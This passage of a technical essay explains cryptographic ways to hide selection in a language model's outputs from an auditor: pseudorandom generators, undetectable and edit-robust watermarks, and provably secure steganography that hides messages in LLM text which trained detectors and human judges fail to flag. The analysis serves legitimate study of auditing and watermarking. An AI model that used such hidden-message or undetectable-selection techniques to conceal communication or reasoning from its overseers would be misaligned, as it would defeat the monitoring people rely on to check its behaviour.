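Complexity theorists have been trying to prove such lower bounds for decades. Chen and colleagues note that the best bound for constant-depth threshold circuits is only slightly more than linear, and that nobody had improved on it in over twenty years. A slightly stronger bound would show that $\mathsf{TC}^0\ne\mathsf{NC}^1$, which would be a major breakthrough. Here $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve, and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is the class for circuits of ordinary logic gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

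The case for large hidden selection depends on unproven assumptions, and probably will for a long time. These assumptions are much better supported than most conjectures, because many people have tried hard to break the systems that depend on them. But even if every known attack on a particular generator fails, an efficient attack that no one has thought of could still succeed.

### A discriminator with more computing power

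A company could respond by using a thousand or a million times as much compute on the discriminator as on producing the outputs. Whether this helps depends on the kind of generator that produced them.

The University of Ottawa notes distinguish two kinds of generator. The first kind takes longer to run than the tests it fools. Complexity theorists use it to remove randomness from algorithms, but an auditor could defeat it by using more resources than the generator does. The second kind fools even tests that use more resources than it does. Cryptographers need this kind because they assume an attacker will use more resources to break a system than honest users use to run it.

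By definition, a cryptographic generator must fool tests that run for longer than it does. The generator $G$ runs in a fixed polynomial time, say $\lambda^2$, while the tests may run in any polynomial time. Squaring the auditor's running time from $\lambda^{50}$ to $\lambda^{100}$ still leaves it polynomial, so the guarantee still applies. In the theorem of Chen and colleagues, the generator has constant depth and the discriminators can be larger than the generator by any polynomial factor.

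The definition gives no guarantee at a fixed seed length, and more compute always helps the auditor a little, but a longer seed can compensate. Against brute force, each extra seed bit doubles the work, so 40 more bits cancel a trillion-fold increase in the auditor's compute and make the generator only slightly slower. When a better attack exists, the seed must grow by more. For Goldreich's generator with TSA, a seed of $n$ bits and an output of $n^{1.2}$ bits, the formula for the guessing attack gives about $2^{64}$ guesses for a 1,024-bit seed. Raising that number by a factor of a trillion takes a seed of about 1,900 bits, less than twice as long.

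The generator's advantage over the auditor shrinks if someone finds a polynomial-time attack, which can happen to any candidate generator. An auditor with exponentially more compute could also detect the outputs by trying every seed. Without either, the seed $s$ would help an auditor far more than extra hardware, because a test that has $s$ can compute $G(s)$ and compare it with the output in about the time the generator took.

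## Selection by a secret rule: undetectable watermarks

A pseudorandom generator hides a large divergence in strings of random-looking bits, but it computes those strings directly instead of choosing among a model's outputs. A watermark can be made by choosing. It is a hidden pattern that lets a company test later whether its model wrote a given text. In one example from watermarking research, a program draws ordinary responses from a language model and discards most of them, using a rule that only the holder of a secret key can check. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) showed that if one-way functions exist, any language model can be given a watermark that no efficient test can detect without the key.

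### What "undetectable" means

A watermarking scheme consists of a random secret key $k$, a program $\mathrm{Wat}_k$ that answers prompts in place of the original model, and a detector that uses $k$ to check whether a text carries the mark. The scheme is *undetectable* if every efficient test $D$ satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr\big[D^{\mathrm{Model},\,\mathrm{Model}}=1\big]-\Pr_k\big[D^{\mathrm{Model},\,\mathrm{Wat}_k}=1\big]\Big|\le\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

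The superscripts show the two systems that $D$ can query. One is always the original model, for comparison, and the other is either the same model or the watermarked version. $D$ can send any prompts and choose each one based on the responses so far. This requirement is stronger than indistinguishability of two fixed distributions, because $D$ can use the prompts on which a watermark is hardest to hide, such as a request to repeat a sentence word for word.

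The detector must also be *sound* and *complete*. It is sound if it has only a negligible probability of flagging text written without the key. It is complete if, except with negligible probability, it flags every marked response that took enough randomness to produce. Christ and colleagues measure this randomness by the *empirical entropy* of a response $x$, $-\log_2 Q(x)$, where $Q$ is the model's distribution for the prompt. A response that the model gives with probability 1/1,024 has an empirical entropy of 10 bits.

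### Drawing until the function returns zeros

The simpler of their two main constructions uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$ that turns any text into $b$ bits. It answers a prompt as follows:

1. Draw a response $x$ from the model.
2. If the empirical entropy of $x$ is at most $6\lambda$ bits, return $x$ unchanged.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing until a response has empirical entropy above $6\lambda$ and $F_k$ maps it to $b$ zeros, and return that response.

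The detector computes $F_k(x)$ and reports a watermark if the result is all zeros. A text independent of the key passes this check with probability $2^{-b}$, which is the false-positive rate.

For long, varied responses, the scheme keeps only outputs from a set with probability about $2^{-b}$ under the base distribution, so for a fixed key the divergence from the base is about $b$ bits. The scheme doesn't change responses below the entropy threshold, so if only a fraction $p$ of responses exceed it, the divergence is about $pb$ bits.

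With $b=10$, the scheme calls the model 1,025 times per response on average. Someone with the key can tell a watermarked response from a base response with an advantage of about 0.999, and would measure about 10 bits of selection per response, or 1,000 bits over a hundred responses. Without the key, no efficient test gains a noticeable advantage, however many watermarked responses it has time to collect.

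### Why nobody notices without the key

The proof is easiest to follow if $F_k$ is a truly random function and no response to any prompt has a probability above $2^{-5\lambda}$. A user who sends $2^\lambda$ prompts causes about $2^{\lambda+b}$ draws from the model, which is at most $2^{2\lambda}$ if $b\le\lambda$. There are then fewer than $2^{4\lambda}$ pairs of draws, and each pair matches with probability at most $2^{-5\lambda}$, so the chance that any response repeats is at most about $2^{-\lambda}$.

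If no input repeats, checking $F_k(x)$ is equivalent to flipping $b$ fresh coins after each draw and keeping the response if they all land tails. The coins are independent of the response, so the response the program keeps has exactly the model's distribution. Averaged over all keys, the selection leaves the distribution unchanged, even though it is about $b$ bits for each individual key.

This argument fails if inputs repeat. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to some question 90 percent of the time, and the scheme has no entropy threshold. $F_k$ gives the same value for "Paris" every time. With $b=10$, this value has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of not being all zeros, in which case the watermarked model never answers "Paris". A user would notice after asking the question a few times.

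The $6\lambda$ threshold prevents such repeats. Let $p$ be the probability that a response exceeds it. If $p\le 2^{-\lambda}$, an efficient user almost never encounters a response that the scheme has altered. If $p$ is larger, conditioning on exceeding the threshold multiplies the probability of each remaining response by at most $2^\lambda$, from below $2^{-6\lambda}$ to below $2^{-5\lambda}$, as the proof requires. For $\lambda=128$ the threshold is 768 bits, which a response averaging 2 bits of entropy per token (a word or part of a word) reaches after 384 tokens.

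The threshold doesn't change the average cost much. The first draw takes one call, and with probability $p$ the program goes on to the loop. A draw in the loop succeeds with probability $p\,2^{-b}$, so the loop takes $2^b/p$ calls on average. The expected total is

$$1+p\cdot\frac{2^b}{p}=1+2^b$$

for every $p$. The cost can be very uneven, though. If one response in a million exceeds the threshold and $b=10$, nearly every prompt takes a single call, but the rare exception takes about a billion.

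The real scheme replaces the random function with a pseudorandom one, $F_k$, and then $b$ can grow no faster than the logarithm of $\lambda$. The proof turns a successful method of detecting the watermark into an attack on $F_k$, and this attack must also run the sampler, which makes roughly $2^b$ draws per response. If $b=c\log_2\lambda$ for a constant $c$, then $2^b=\lambda^c$ and the attack is efficient, which contradicts the security of $F_k$. If $b$ grew in proportion to $\lambda$, the attack would take exponential time, which would not contradict the security of $F_k$.

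When $b$ is logarithmic, the false-positive rate shrinks only polynomially, so the scheme is not fully sound. It is also slow, since each additional bit doubles the number of calls, and 20 bits would take about a million calls per response.

### A watermark in a single pass

The main construction of Christ and colleagues takes much less computation because it marks the text as the model generates it. They encode each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, so that the model in effect generates one bit at a time.

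Let $p_j$ be the model's probability that bit $j$ is 1, given the text so far. An ordinary sampler can draw a uniform random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 and output $x_j=1$ if $u_j\le p_j$, and $x_j=0$ otherwise. The bit is then 1 with probability exactly $p_j$. The watermarked model does the same, except that the key holder can later reproduce its random numbers.

The key holder gives each bit a score,

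$$s(x_j,u_j)=\begin{cases}\ln(1/u_j)&\text{if }x_j=1\\ \ln\big(1/(1-u_j)\big)&\text{if }x_j=0.\end{cases}$$

If somebody else wrote the text, $u_j$ has no relation to $x_j$, and the average score is $\int_0^1\ln(1/u)\,du=1$. In marked text, a 1 appears only when $u_j$ is small and a 0 only when it is large, so the average is higher:

$$\int_0^{p_j}\ln\frac1u\,du+\int_0^{1-p_j}\ln\frac1u\,du=1+\ln 2\cdot H(p_j),$$

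where $H(p_j)$ is the entropy of the bit. If the model is evenly split between 0 and 1, the average score rises from 1 to 1.69. If it gives one value a probability of 0.9, the average is 1.33, and if it is certain, there is no increase at all. Summed over a whole response, the expected excess is $\ln 2$ times the entropy of the model's response. The detector needs the text and the random numbers to compute the score, but it doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities.

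Reusing the same random numbers for every response would give the watermark away, because the same positions would lean the same way each time. The scheme therefore needs a *nonce*, a label that is different for each response, and the detector must be able to recover it from the text alone. Christ and colleagues use the beginning of the response itself:

1. Sample bits in the ordinary way until they have accumulated $\lambda$ bits of empirical entropy. Call this prefix $r$.
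2. For each later bit $j$, compute $u_j=F_k(r,j)$, reading the function's output as a number between 0 and 1, and output 1 if $u_j\le p_j$.

The probability that response number $t$ has the same prefix as an earlier one is at most $(t-1)\,2^{-\lambda}$. With $\lambda=128$ and a billion responses, the chance of any repeat is about $2^{-69}$. As long as the prefixes are all different, $F_k$ never receives the same input twice. If $F_k were a random function, it would then supply fresh random numbers for every bit, and the responses would have exactly the model's distribution. Since the sampler runs in polynomial time, no efficient test could detect that $F_k$ had replaced the random function.

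The detector has no record of where the prefix ended, so it tries every possible prefix. For each one, it adds up the scores of the remaining $n$ bits, and it reports a watermark if any total exceeds $n+\lambda\sqrt n$. For a text of $L$ bits, the probability of a false alarm is at most $L\,(4/5)^\lambda$. With $\lambda=128$ and 1,000 tokens, this bound is less than one in a hundred million.

This construction hides a divergence of far more than 10 bits. Once the key and the prefix are fixed, $F_k$ determines the rest of the response, so the log of $P(x)/Q(x)$ is the empirical entropy of all the text after the prefix. For a 1,000-token response with 2 bits of entropy per token and $\lambda=128$, the divergence for a fixed key is about 1,870 bits, although the program ran the model only once and discarded nothing.

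### How much entropy a watermark needs

Christ and colleagues prove that their detector finds the mark, except with negligible probability, in any response of $L$ bits whose empirical entropy is at least

$$\frac{4}{\ln 2}\,\lambda\sqrt L.$$

This is the scheme's $O(\lambda\sqrt L)$ completeness bound, and the square root comes from noise in the scores. In unmarked text each score has a standard deviation of 1, so the sum of $L$ scores typically differs from its mean by about $\sqrt L$. To be detected, the watermark has to raise the sum by clearly more than that. A modified scheme, which starts a new nonce whenever enough entropy has accumulated, can detect the mark in an excerpt that satisfies the same bound with 8 in place of 4.

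These guarantees are very conservative for texts of ordinary length. With $\lambda=128$ the bound is about $739\sqrt L$ bits, so even if every bit were a fair coin flip, the text would need about 546,000 bits, or 32,000 tokens. A detector can use different values of $\lambda$ for the nonce length and the score threshold. By a rough normal approximation, a detector with a threshold of $n+7\sqrt n$ would usually find the mark in about 900 tokens with 2 bits of entropy each, and its false-positive rate would be below one in ten million. Encoding the tokens more compactly would further reduce the length of text needed.

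A key holder who also has the prompt and the model could do even better by regenerating the text from each possible prefix and checking for an exact match. If the text after a given prefix has 40 bits of empirical entropy, an unmarked text would match from that prefix with probability $2^{-40}$.

No undetectable scheme can mark responses with very little entropy. At most $2^t$ responses to a prompt can have an empirical entropy of $t$ bits or less, because each has a probability of at least $2^{-t}$. A tester can sample the models with and without the watermark often enough to estimate the probability of each of these responses. If a sound scheme marked a noticeable share of them, some of the probabilities would differ between the two models, and the tester would detect it. The number of samples needed grows exponentially in $t$, so the test is feasible for an answer with 10 bits of entropy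 but infeasible for one with several hundred.

An undetectable scheme can watermark a response only if that particular response has enough entropy, even when the model's average entropy is high. Suppose a model returns an empty reply 99 percent of the time and a string of 100,000 random bits otherwise. Its average entropy is over 1,000 bits, but the scheme can mark only the non-empty replies, about one in a hundred.

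The same limit lets users remove any undetectable watermark if they can specify how a response begins. They ask the watermarked model for a response and keep only its first token, then repeatedly ask it to continue the text kept so far, keeping only the first new token each time. A single token has so few possible values that repeated sampling would expose the watermark unless the token's distribution were almost exactly the base model's. The assembled text therefore has almost exactly the base distribution. Christ and colleagues calculate that at GPT-4's prices in 2023, an 8,000-token response would have cost about \$960 by this method and \$0.48 in the usual way.

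### Watermarks that outsiders can detect

Many watermarks don't meet this standard. A common design uses a hash function (a fixed scrambling rule) to label about half the vocabulary "green" and raises the probability of green tokens. Whoever has the rule counts the green tokens in a text and looks for a surplus.

This changes the distribution, and anyone who can sample the model with and without the watermark can detect the change without knowing the rule. Suppose a model begins its reply to some prompt with "Yes" half the time, and the watermark raises this to 60 percent. In 1,000 replies, "Yes" appears about 500 times without the watermark and 600 times with it, a difference much larger than the standard deviation of about 16.

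*SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking, ranks schemes by how well they preserve the model's distribution. Green-token schemes guarantee only *low distortion*, meaning that they change each token's distribution by a limited amount, and these changes can add up over a long text or many texts. A *distortion-free* scheme preserves the distribution of any single response, but not necessarily the joint distribution of several responses. Undetectability is the strongest guarantee because it covers as many responses as an efficient test can use.

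One kind of distortion-free scheme uses the same stored list of random numbers for every response. Each response looks normal on its own, but the word at any given position is biased the same way in every response. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, point out that storing many lists and picking one at random doesn't solve the problem. The detector has to try every list, so an efficient detector can handle only polynomially many. An efficient test can then collect enough responses to find some that share a list.

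According to Christ and colleagues, a watermark that Scott Aaronson described in 2022 comes closer. Its outputs are indistinguishable from the model's as long as no two of them share a passage of a certain length, but a user who chooses the prompts can force the model to repeat long passages. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, likewise conclude that many existing watermarks are detectable, because their outputs follow patterns simple enough for an observer to learn from samples.

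A secret key alone doesn't guarantee that selection is hidden. The rule must also avoid leaving the same trace in many responses, which the two Christ–Gunn–Zamir constructions do by never giving $F_k$ the same input twice.

### Codes that survive editing

The token-by-token watermark is fragile. Changing a single bit of the prefix changes every later random number, and even the version for excerpts needs a long stretch of unedited text. Users can remove the watermark by asking the model to put an emoji between words and then deleting the emojis.

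Deriving each random number from only the previous $\ell$ bits would limit the damage from an edit, so the watermark would survive when the share of changed bits is well below $1/\ell$. But after about $2^{\ell/2}$ samples, some sequence of $\ell$ bits will have occurred twice, and the resulting correlations reveal the watermark. Tolerating changes to a fixed share of the text requires a constant $\ell$, and then a constant number of samples is enough to expose the watermark.

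Christ and Gunn avoided this trade-off with *pseudorandom codes*. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some of the bits change. A pseudorandom code also does this, but no efficient test can distinguish its codewords from fresh random strings without the decoding key. Such codes are hard to build because redundancy is a pattern, and this pattern must be undetectable without the key.

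To mark a text, the program draws a new codeword and uses its bits to steer the sampling. Let $p$ be the model's probability that the next bit is 1, and let $c$ be the codeword's bit. If $p\le\tfrac12$, the program outputs 1 with probability $2p$ when $c=1$, and always outputs 0 when $c=0$. Since $c$ looks like a fair coin, the output is 1 with overall probability $p$. For $p>\tfrac12$, the rule is the mirror image. The output matches the codeword with probability $\tfrac12+\min(p,1-p)$, which is 100 percent when $p=\tfrac12$, 80 percent when $p=0.3$, and 50 percent when $p$ is 0 or 1. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword that the key holder tries to decode.

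Their code relies on secret *parity checks*, small sets of positions whose bits add up to an even number in every noise-free codeword. To encode, the program picks a random string that satisfies all the checks and flips some of its bits at random. About half the checks fail in an unrelated string, and somewhat fewer fail in a noisy codeword. If each check covers 10 positions and one bit in ten is flipped, about 44.6 percent of the checks fail. With 10,000 checks, the key holder would count about 4,460 failures instead of 5,000, and chance typically shifts the count by only about 50.

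Christ and Gunn let the size of the checks grow in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the codeword in bits. If each check covered a constant number of positions, an outsider could try all possible checks in polynomial time. If each covered many more than about $\log n$ positions, noise would drown out the signal.

Their proof that codewords look random depends on *learning parity with noise* (LPN). This is the problem of telling noisy codewords of a random linear code from random strings, even with a full description of the code. They need one of two assumptions:

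- LPN is hard even for programs that run for $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ steps, or
- LPN and a problem called *planted XOR* are both hard for polynomial-time programs. Planted XOR asks whether a set of strings that looks like a random linear space satisfies a hidden parity check on a few positions.

Both options assume more than the existence of one-way functions. An anonymous reviewer for CRYPTO 2024 pointed out that a published theorem implied the planted XOR assumption was false for the parameters in an early version of the paper. Christ and Gunn changed the parameters and kept all their results. The problem didn't affect their proof from LPN alone.

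Under either assumption, if the text has enough entropy, the watermark survives random flips of any constant fraction of its bits, as long as that fraction is below one half. If the text also, roughly speaking, doesn't repeat words too often, the watermark survives random deletion of any constant fraction below 100 percent. To handle deletions, the program encodes each bit of the codeword as the majority value in a block of random bits. That majority usually stays the same when some of the block is missing.

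In the *public-key* version of these codes, encoding and decoding use different keys, and the codewords look random even to someone who has the encoding key. An auditor could therefore have the complete sampling program, including that key, and still be unable to tell its outputs from the base model's. With the pseudorandom generator and both Christ–Gunn–Zamir schemes, however, the secret used to produce the outputs is enough to recognize them.

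### Edits and low-entropy text: results from 2026

Inserting or deleting a single bit shifts everything after it, so most parity checks read the wrong positions. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general way to turn a code that tolerates flipped bits into one that also tolerates insertions and deletions. It uses a known random mapping that copies a string bit by bit into a longer one, flipping a coin at each step to decide whether to move to the next bit or repeat the current one. If two strings differ by $k$ edits, their images differ in only about $k^2$ positions with constant probability. The encoder runs the mapping backwards on a codeword of the original code, and the decoder runs it forwards on the edited text.

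The resulting binary code works with a public encoding key and needs no assumption beyond those of Christ and Gunn. But it tolerates at most $n^{1-c}$ edits in a codeword of $n$ bits, for any chosen constant $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c=\tfrac12$, that is on the order of 1,000 edits in a million bits. The tolerable share shrinks as codewords get longer. An earlier binary code withstands edits to a constant share of positions, but it needs a secret encoding key and relies on the *permuted codes conjecture*, which is roughly that codewords of certain ordinary codes look random after a secret shuffling of their positions and symbols. Huang and colleagues describe this conjecture as less standard. They report that other researchers have found strong barriers to using generic cryptographic tools alone to build codes that tolerate a constant error rate.

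Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, reduced the entropy that an edit-resistant watermark needs. Earlier edit-resistant schemes that made no extra assumptions about the text required many tokens to have entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for GPT-4. The new scheme requires only one bit of empirical entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens, over a long enough passage.

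The method is best-of-two selection with a secret rule. For each token, the program draws two candidates from the model, and a secret hash function assigns each a 0 or a 1. If the values differ, the program outputs the candidate whose value matches the next bit of a pseudorandom codeword. Otherwise it picks one at random. Because the codeword's bits look like coin flips, the choice between the candidates does too, and the output keeps the model's distribution.

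If the first candidate token has a probability of at most one half, the second differs from it at least half the time, and different candidates get different hash values half the time. The program can therefore choose a token that matches the codeword in at least a quarter of cases. In the rest, the output matches by chance half the time, so the match rate is at least $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac58$. That is enough for the code to correct the errors over a long passage, even after someone has replaced almost half the tokens at random.

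| Scheme | Entropy needed | Changes it survives | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues, main scheme | Order of $\lambda\sqrt L$ bits in total | Changes that leave a long block intact | One-way functions |
| Christ and Gunn | Order of the log of the vocabulary size, in many tokens | Random flips of just under half the bits | LPN against $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ steps, or LPN and planted XOR |
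| Mazor and colleagues | One bit, in many tokens | Random replacement of just under half the tokens | LPN against $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ steps |
| Mazor and colleagues, edit version | One bit, in many tokens throughout the text | Arbitrary edits to a small constant share of tokens | Permuted codes conjecture |

The edit version tolerates very few changes. The share of edits it tolerates scales roughly with the fourth power of the share of tokens that have a bit of entropy. For random deletions, Mazor and colleagues rely on an assumption about how errors spread through the text, and they consider it unrealistic for most natural language. They also note that the original Christ–Gunn–Zamir scheme already works on text with less than one bit of entropy per token if a large enough block stays unchanged.

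Wang and Shang consider none of the earlier undetectable watermarks practical. They object that the Christ–Gunn–Zamir scheme doesn't survive edits and that the error model of Christ and Gunn is unrealistic for language models. Both objections are about whether the key holder can still find the mark in edited text. Someone who only wants to hide selection doesn't need that, so the Christ–Gunn–Zamir scheme is enough. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, and it runs the model once per response.

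## Hidden messages, and what averaging over the secret does to the distance

A watermark lets its key holder learn only whether a particular model wrote a text. *Steganography* hides whole messages in ordinary-looking communication, so that nobody without the key can read or even notice them. Christ and colleagues point out that applying a standard definition from steganography to watermarks gives their definition of undetectability.

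The older field also helps clarify whether we should measure hidden selection's distance from the base for a fixed key or for the average over keys. For a fixed key, the outputs can follow a distribution many bits away from the base. An auditor without the key sees the average of these distributions over all possible keys, which may be identical to the base.

### Two definitions of security

Simmons described the standard setting in 1983. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other. If he finds a code or an encrypted message, he puts them both in solitary confinement. Encryption alone therefore doesn't help them, and they need letters that look like the ones they would have written anyway.

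An ordinary letter is a *cover text*, and a letter with a hidden message is a *stego text*. Let $Q$ be the distribution of cover texts and $P$ that of stego texts. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000; first version 1998) measures security by the relative entropy $D(Q\,\|\,P)$. A scheme is perfectly secure if $D(Q\,\|\,P)=0$, which means that the distributions are identical. A divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ bits limits how well any warden inspecting the letters can detect stego texts, even with unlimited computing power. A warden who never flags a cover text must miss a stego text with probability at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$, which is at least 99.3 percent when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

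Cachin reverses the order of $P$ and $Q$ used here to measure the amount of selection. The two divergences are zero in the same cases, but Cachin's is infinite if the base could produce any text, however rare, that the scheme never sends.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, replaced this requirement with computational indistinguishability, so that a scheme only has to fool wardens who run in polynomial time. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in the 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, give the warden every other advantage. He knows the scheme, the distribution of innocent letters and the history of the correspondence, and he even chooses the messages that Alice hides. He then queries a system that returns either stego texts containing his messages (ST) or cover texts of the same length (CT). The scheme is secure if every efficient warden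 $W$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[W^{\mathrm{ST}}=1]-\Pr[W^{\mathrm{CT}}=1]\big|\le\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

The warden doesn't know the key or which of the two systems he is querying, and he knows everything else.

Their simplest scheme hides one bit. Alice draws a letter from the ordinary distribution and applies a keyed pseudorandom function that maps each letter to 0 or 1. If the result equals her bit, she sends the letter. Otherwise she draws a second letter and sends that one regardless. If the function were truly random, she would send the first draw half the time and the second draw half the time. Hopper and colleagues prove that each letter would then have exactly the ordinary distribution, whichever bit she hides. Bob recovers the right bit from a letter about three quarters of the time, so Alice repeats it in many letters and he takes a majority vote. The function's input includes a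 counter so that each letter gets a new coin flip.

### How much a text can hide

The entropy of a text limits the number of bits it can hide. Once the key is fixed, Bob computes the message from the text, so a random message of $w$ bits needs a text with at least $w$ bits of entropy. If stego texts follow the base distribution, they have the same entropy as the base. So if the model gives the same reply to a prompt almost every time, its replies to that prompt can hide almost nothing.

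A warden can catch a scheme that hides too much. Suppose Alice's most likely letter has probability 1/8, and her scheme hides 4 bits in every letter. Under any one key, that letter decodes to only one of the 16 possible messages, so if the messages are random, she sends it at most 1/16 of the time. For at least one message, then, she must send it at most 1/16 of the time. The warden asks her to send each message repeatedly, and for that message he sees the letter at most half as often as he would if she were hiding nothing. Hopper and colleagues turn this argument into a test whose number of samples is polynomial in 8, the inverse of the letter's probability.

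The number of draws is a second limit. Hopper and colleagues consider schemes that can only draw samples and must work for any kind of communication. If Alice draws $t$ documents and then invents a new one, the warden may be able to tell. In their example, every document is a random number $x$ followed by $p(x)$, for a secret polynomial $p$ of high enough degree that $t$ samples don't determine it. The warden can draw one or two more documents than Alice did, work out $p$, and check whether the one Alice invented is valid. She therefore has to send one of the $t$ documents she drew, and a choice among $t$ documents conveys at most about $\log_2 t$ bits. Hiding 8 bits takes about 256 draws, and hiding 40 bits about a trillion.

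Language models remove this second limit because a sender can use their probabilities for every possible next token to build a suitable text directly. The method in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) starts with a list of about a million candidate messages. The sender draws a token from the model for each candidate, using pseudorandom numbers that the receiver can reproduce, and outputs the token drawn for the real message. The receiver discards every candidate with a different token. A token of probability $p$ leaves about a fraction $p$ of the list, so it conveys about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is its empirical entropy. The sender then extends the surviving candidates by one or more bits and repeats the process.

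In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) treat the whole message as one large number. They divide the range of possible numbers among the tokens in proportion to the tokens' probabilities, output the token whose share contains the number, and repeat the division within that share. Before each step they shift the number around the current range by a pseudorandom offset, so that no two steps rely on the same randomness.

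Both methods use nearly all of the available entropy:

| Model | Scheme | Entropy (bits per token) | Hidden bits per token | Trained detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yan and Murawaki | 5.93 | 5.93 | 48.9–51.1% accuracy |
| OPT-1.3b | Yan and Murawaki | 4.67 | 4.70 | 48.1–52.6% accuracy |
| Llama-2-7b | Yan and Murawaki | 3.52 | 3.57 | 47.7–51.3% accuracy |
| Qwen2 | Pang and Bai | 1.59 | 1.60 | 50.6% F1 |
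| Mistral v0.3 | Pang and Bai | 0.80 | 0.79 | 50.1% F1 |
| Llama 3 | Pang and Bai | 0.67 | 0.67 | 51.2% F1 |

Yan and Murawaki attribute the values slightly above the entropy to sampling error. The large difference between the top and bottom halves of the table probably comes more from the models and prompts than from the schemes. In the top half, the models continued ten words of web text, which leaves many plausible next words. In the bottom half, they answered instructions in a chat format, where the next word is often nearly certain. At 0.67 bits per token, an 800-token answer from Llama 3 can hide about 540 bits, or 67 characters at 8 bits each. 800 tokens from GPT-2 could hide nearly nine times as much.

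Pang and Bai also measured three schemes from 2025 on the same models. On Qwen2, SparSamp hid 1.36 bits per token, Shimmer 1.15 and a third scheme, which they call Group, 1.09. These schemes lose capacity when several messages lead to the same token. SparSamp, for instance, spaces out the random numbers it assigns to messages so that the receiver can tell the messages apart, and the gaps go unused.

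The detectors did little or no better than guessing. Yan and Murawaki fine-tuned three pretrained text classifiers, all BERT or RoBERTa networks, for each model. The nine classifiers' accuracies ranged from 47.7 to 52.6 percent, where 50 percent is chance. Three human judges, who saw 250 texts of each kind, scored between 46.6 and 50.6 percent. Pang and Bai report F1 scores, which combine a detector's precision with the share of stego texts it finds, and random guessing also gives about 50 percent. Detectors scored between 50.1 and 51.2 percent against Pang and Bai's own scheme, and between 50.8 and 55.3 percent against the three from 2025.

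These tests are too small to establish security by themselves. Pang and Bai had 1,000 texts of each kind and kept a fifth for testing, or about 400 texts per test set. Chance typically shifts an accuracy measured on 400 texts by about 2.5 percentage points, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.05, so a real advantage of that size could easily go unnoticed. The experiments are more useful for checking that the programs do what the proofs assume. Small errors can matter when an auditor collects a lot of text. For an older scheme based on arithmetic coding, Yan and Murawaki measured an average divergence of about 0.002 bits per token on GPT-2, which would add up to roughly 20 bits over 10,000 tokens.

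### Texts that match the wrong base

A letter might match the output distribution of a language model exactly and still be strange for Alice to send. It could contradict last week's letter, or be far more fluent than anything she has written. A warden who reads for content would notice, even though the embedding added no divergence.

Data packets on a computer network carry consecutive sequence numbers. If Alice models ordinary traffic as independent draws from a fixed distribution, a scheme that reproduces this model perfectly will send packets out of order. Hopper and colleagues use this example to explain why they define the base over the whole sequence of communication, with each document drawn conditional on everything before it.

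The fault in such cases is in the choice of base and not in the hiding. Yan and Murawaki separate the two using the triangle inequality for total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{real},\text{stego})\le\mathrm{TV}(\text{real},\text{model})+\mathrm{TV}(\text{model},\text{stego}).$$

Suppose the model's letters are at distance 0.3 from real ones, and embedding a message adds no further distance. The warden's best advantage on one letter is then 0.3. He would have the same advantage if Alice let the model write her letters and hid nothing in them, so his advantage comes only from detecting that she used a model.

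A good base may still be hard to find. Hopper and colleagues prove that any secure scheme that runs without access to real communication contains a program whose outputs are indistinguishable from it. Without such access, hiding messages securely in human correspondence would require a program that can imitate that correspondence. They also warn that their proofs assume perfect, independent draws. A person who supplies the drafts may be unable to write a second letter as if the first didn't exist, and a real warden could exploit this. Pang and Bai add that their scheme protects only the content of a text, so someone who monitors when and how often Alice sends messages may still notice something.

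When an auditor compares a model's optimized outputs with its original ones, the base is the original model. If both sets of outputs come from the same prompts and sampling settings, the first term on the right of the inequality is zero by definition. If the prompts differ, a discriminator may tell the two sets apart by recognizing the prompts, even if nobody has selected any outputs.

### Splitting the distance in two

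Let $P_k$ be the distribution of outputs when the key is $k$, and let $\bar P$ be the average of $P_k$ over random keys. An auditor who has one output and no key sees a single sample from $\bar P$. The derivation below uses a standard identity from information theory, but it doesn't come from the steganography papers.

For any output $x$ that is possible under key $k$,

$$\log_2\frac{P_k(x)}{Q(x)}=\log_2\frac{P_k(x)}{\bar P(x)}+\log_2\frac{\bar P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

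Now average over outputs drawn from $P_k$, and then over keys. The left side becomes the average amount of selection for a known key. The first term on the right becomes the *mutual information* $I(K;X)$ between the key $K$ and the output $X$, which is the average number of bits that an output reveals about the key. The last term depends only on $x$, and averaged over keys $x$ follows $\bar P$, so this term becomes the divergence of $\bar P$ from $Q$:

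$$\mathbb{E}_k\,D(P_k\,\|\,Q)=I(K;X)+D(\bar P\,\|\,Q).$$

The split can vary. For example, suppose the base produces $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ with equal probability, and the key is a single random bit. The selector keeps two of the four outputs under each key, which is always one bit of selection.

| Kept under key 0 | Kept under key 1 | Selection for a known key | Information about the key | Distance of the average from the base |
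|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a,b$ | $c,d$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| $a,b$ | $a,c$ | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| $a,b$ | $a,b$ | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

If one key keeps $\{a,b\}$ and the other keeps $\{c,d\}$, all four outputs are equally likely to someone who doesn't know the key. If both keys keep $\{a,b\}$, even someone without the key can see that $c$ and $d$ never occur.

### A fresh key for each output

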